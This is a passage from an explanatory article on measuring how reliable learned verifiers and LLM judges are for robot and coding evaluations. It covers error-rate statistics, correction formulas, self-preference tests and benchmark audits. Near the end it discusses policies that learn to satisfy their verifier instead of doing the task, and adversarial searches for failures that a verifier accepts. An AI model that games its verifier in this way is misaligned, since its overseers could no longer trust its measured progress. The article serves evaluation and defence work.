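| 60 | 5% | 200 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |

Testing a verifier takes longer when the robot is better, because failures are rarer. A robot that fails a tenth of the time needs about 3,000 attempts to produce 300 failures. A few wrong acceptances also considerably raise the upper limit on the verifier's true error rate. If it accepts three of the 60 failures, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 12%.

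These limits assume that the attempts are independent. *CORE-RL* (2026), which describes a way to certify the failure rates of learned policies, therefore draws a new starting state and new random disturbances for every episode. Sixty failures from six kitchens, ten in each, may not be independent. If the verifier always gives the same verdict on all ten failures in a kitchen, the test has only six independent results, and the limit rises from 5% to 39%.

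Breaking the results down leaves fewer examples in each group, which makes the estimates less certain. If half of the 60 failures involve a sugar bowl and the verifier rejects all 30, its false acceptance rate for sugar bowls could still be about 10%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, has the same problem with success rates. With 10 trials of a task, the margin of error for a robot that succeeds half the time is about 30 percentage points either way. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task, which reduces the margin to about 10 points. A developer who can't test that many examples of every kind of failure could concentrate on the kinds that would do the most harm.

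### Correcting a reported success rate

Once the error rates are known, a developer can use them to correct a success rate that came from the verifier. As before, p is the robot's true success rate and A the share of attempts that the verifier accepts. With t for the share of successes accepted and s for the share of failures rejected,

A = p·t + (1 − p)(1 − s)

Solving for p gives

p = (A + s − 1) / (t + s − 1)

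The mug verifier accepted 73.8% of all attempts, including 90% of the successful ones (t = 0.90), and rejected 64% of the failed ones (s = 0.64). The corrected success rate is (0.738 + 0.64 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.64 − 1) = 0.378 / 0.54 = 0.70, which matches the true rate in that example.

Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that judge other models' answers, and shows that an uncorrected score can be too high or too low. The mug verifier overstates a robot's success rate when the true rate is below 78% and understates it when the true rate is higher.

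The denominator, t + s − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts successes and failures at the same rate. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the other numbers. When J is 0.54, an error of one percentage point in A becomes an error of almost two points in p. When balanced accuracy is 0.60, J is only 0.20, and the same error in A becomes an error of five points in p.

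The developer also has to estimate t and s from a limited number of labels. Suppose people labelled 100 successes and 100 failures, and the verifier then judged 2,000 new attempts. The confidence interval that Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend, which includes the uncertainty in both error rates, runs from about 61% to 81%, a margin of about ten points either way. If people had instead judged 200 randomly chosen attempts and ignored the verifier, the margin would have been about six points. For a verifier this weak, the correction wastes human labels. It becomes worthwhile with a much better verifier, such as one with t = 0.98 and s = 0.95, for which the margin falls below four points.

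#### Reusing error rates for another robot

A developer could save labels by measuring t and s once and applying them to every robot, but this works only if the verifier judges all the robots equally well. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption on exam answers from two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. In that subject, a corrected comparison that used the same error rates for both models confidently ranked the worse model first.

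The same thing can happen in the mug example. In the earlier comparison, the verifier gave 83% to the worse robot, which put away the sugar bowl whenever it failed, and 69% to the better one. Correcting both scores with t = 0.90 and s = 0.64 gives 87% and 61%, which widens the worse robot's false lead from 14 points to 26. The developer has to measure the error rates on each robot's own attempts, as Fiedler recommends for language models.

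Another method, PPI++, starts from human labels on each robot's attempts and uses the verdicts only to refine the result:

estimate = success rate in the labelled sample + λ × (A on all attempts − A on the labelled sample)

If the labelled sample happens to contain unusually easy attempts, the verifier will probably accept more of them than usual, and the second term lowers the estimate. The weight λ is small when the verdicts carry little information, so a bad verifier affects the estimate less. In the mug example, 200 random labels and 2,000 verdicts would give a margin of about five points, slightly better than the labels alone. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ stayed reliable when the verifier judged one model better than the other. But it needs a labelled sample that resembles the attempts under test. If the sample comes from easier kitchens, PPI-style estimates can be biased, whereas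 the correction with t and s still works as long as the verifier's error rates are the same in both sets of kitchens.

### Testing for shared error

A developer can test whether a verifier shares the actor's errors or is lenient with every system by comparing how often it accepts the actor's failures with how often it accepts other systems' failures, without telling it which system produced each one.

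The comparison is fair only if the failures are equally difficult to judge. A model tends to fail on hard questions, where it is also a poor judge, so it may approve wrong answers there whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for this by using another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge compares its own wrong answer with a better reference answer, then compares the other model's wrong answer with the same reference. Its self-preference is

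Δ = P(votes for its own wrong answer) − P(votes for the other model's wrong answer)

The team repeated four earlier self-preference experiments with this control, which accounted for an average of 89.6% of the bias the original methods measured. On a reading comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout's apparent bias fell from 35.3% to 6.5%. Some bias remained, and for Gemma 2 9B on open-ended requests it was still 22.9%.

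For a household robot, the equivalent of the same question is the same task in the same scene. In an example with invented numbers, the robot and another built on a different model both fail in 50 scenes. The verifier, which uses the first robot's model, judges all 100 failures.

| | Other robot's failure accepted | Other robot's failure rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own robot's failure accepted | 12 | 18 | 30 |
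| Own robot's failure rejected | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 18 | 32 | 50 |

The verifier accepts 60% of its own robot's failures and 36% of the other robot's. Only the 24 scenes where it accepted one robot's failure and rejected the other's help show whether this difference is due to chance. If it made no difference whose failure it was, the verifier should accept each robot's failure in about half of those scenes, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6, in either direction, would happen about 2% of the time.

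The first robot's failures might still be more convincing to any verifier. The developer can check this by giving the same failures to an unrelated verifier. If it accepts 50% of the first robot's failures and 40% of the other's, 10 of the 24 percentage points probably come from more convincing failures, and the remaining 14 from the original verifier's connection to the first robot. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on scientific requests, uses the same subtraction with scores instead of acceptance rates. It found a negligible self-preference of +0.11 for Grok 4.5. Another judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked a model from its own company second of nine, while both other judges ranked that model fourth. With many systems, developers can use a statistical model to make these adjustments all at once. Jin and colleagues did this and found that six models favoured their own errors.

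The test should match the scenes but not the failures themselves. A picture of a sugar bowl in a drawer looks the same whichever robot put it there, so the verifier will treat both cases alike. If the robot and its verifier share an error, the robot will produce more of the failures that its verifier accepts, and pairing each failure with an identical one from the other robot would remove that difference. Using only scenes where both robots fail would also leave out failures that only the first robot makes, which probably include some of the shared errors.

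### When the answer key is wrong

All these calculations treat the human labels as correct. Wan and colleagues point out that researchers report a verifier's agreement with people far more often than they report the people's error rate. In *RoboGaze* (2026), two annotators with robotics training labelled model-generated videos of robot tasks. Their agreement on whether a video contained a failure had a Cohen's kappa of 0.74. They agreed more on the general category of a failure than on its exact type, so a breakdown by kind of failure should use categories that people can tell apart.

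A few wrong labels can make a good verifier look bad. Suppose a verifier never makes a mistake, but people mislabel 5% of attempts at random. Among 140 successes and 60 failures, they would label 7 successes as failures and 3 failures as successes. The verifier would accept 7 of the 64 attempts labeled as failures, so its false acceptance rate would appear to be 11%. If the robot succeeded 90% of the time instead of 70%, the apparent rate would be 32%, because there would be more successes to mislabel and fewer real failures.

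Rechecking every disagreement between verifier and labeller would catch these mistakes, but it can only raise the verifier's measured accuracy, so the developer should also recheck a random sample of the cases where they agreed. Jin and colleagues did something similar to check a language model's labels. An expert who couldn't see the labels judged 100 of the answers and reached the same result on 98.

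#### Two audits of coding tests

Written tests can be wrong even after experts have reviewed them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A coding agent sees a description of a bug, changes the code and passes if the result satisfies hidden tests. Three experts reviewed each problem before the set's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

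In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called get_annotation, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug, but its tests checked the fixes for three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

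The auditors chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. Choosing these problems also made the audit better at finding tests that reject correct work than at finding tests that accept faulty work.

OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which is evidence that their training data included them. Similarly, if a developer publishes the recordings used to test a robot's verifier, those recordings could end up in the training data for the next version of the verifier.

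OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed a judgement before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1% of the set) to be broken, while AI agents and a researcher counted 200 (27.4%) in a separate review. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

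This audit also found tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so the real number of faulty tests could be higher.

### Nine numbers to publish

Wan and colleagues propose nine metrics that would let others judge a claim about a robot verifier.

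| Metric | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts | The number behind every success rate |
| Error rate by type | False acceptances and false rejections, with the number of labels for each |
| Type of attempt | Whether a person, a script or the policy under test controlled the robot |
| Agreement with people | The rate, the number of labels and how often two people agree |
| Calibration | The verifier's score minus the actual success rate of attempts with that score |
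| Transfer to another robot | Error on an unfamiliar type of robot minus error on the types used in training |
| Confirmed training gain | The improvement measured by verifiers that played no part in training, divided by the improvement measured by the training verifier |
| Error over training | Error on attempts from the first and last versions of the policy |
| False acceptances under search | Failures found by deliberately looking for ones that the verifier accepts |

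The metrics listed from independent attempts through transfer apply to verifiers that rank or filter attempts, and developers have usually measured most of them already. Confirmed training gain, error over training and false acceptances under search apply when a policy learns from the verifier's verdicts or has to pass its checks while working. According to Wan and colleagues, who stopped collecting papers in July 2026, no one in robotics had yet run the kind of search these three metrics require against a learned verifier.

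The confirmed training gain matters most for a robot that learns from its own verdicts. Suppose training raises the share of attempts that the training verifier accepts from 74% to 92%, while the share that a panel of other verifiers accepts rises from 70% to 76%. The panel's gain is 6 points and the training verifier's is 18, so the panel confirms only a third of the gain. A ratio near 1 means the panel confirms nearly all of the gain, and a negative ratio means the panel's acceptance rate fell while the training verifier's rose. The developer should publish both gains along with the ratio, because the ratio is unstable when the training verifier's gain is small. Researchers have found that weak verifiers for language models can produce gains that an independent panel doesn't confirm, and that the gap widens as training continues.

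The panel can also give an earlier warning by judging, at regular points in training, the attempts that the training verifier has accepted. If the panel rejects a growing share of them, the policy is probably learning to satisfy its verifier instead of doing the task. Wan and colleagues note that the simulators and training systems needed for this are already public.

If the panel's models also mistake sugar bowls for mugs, the ratio could be close to 1 while the robot gets worse. At least one member should therefore use other evidence, such as the weight of the object in the drawer, and a person should check a sample of the attempts that the whole panel accepts.

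A developer could search for false acceptances by having a program rearrange the mug, the bowl and the drawer in a simulator until the verifier accepts a failed attempt. Developers of robot reward models publish claims about how well their own models resist such exploitation, but Wan and colleagues found no shared benchmark that tests different verifiers on the same attempts.
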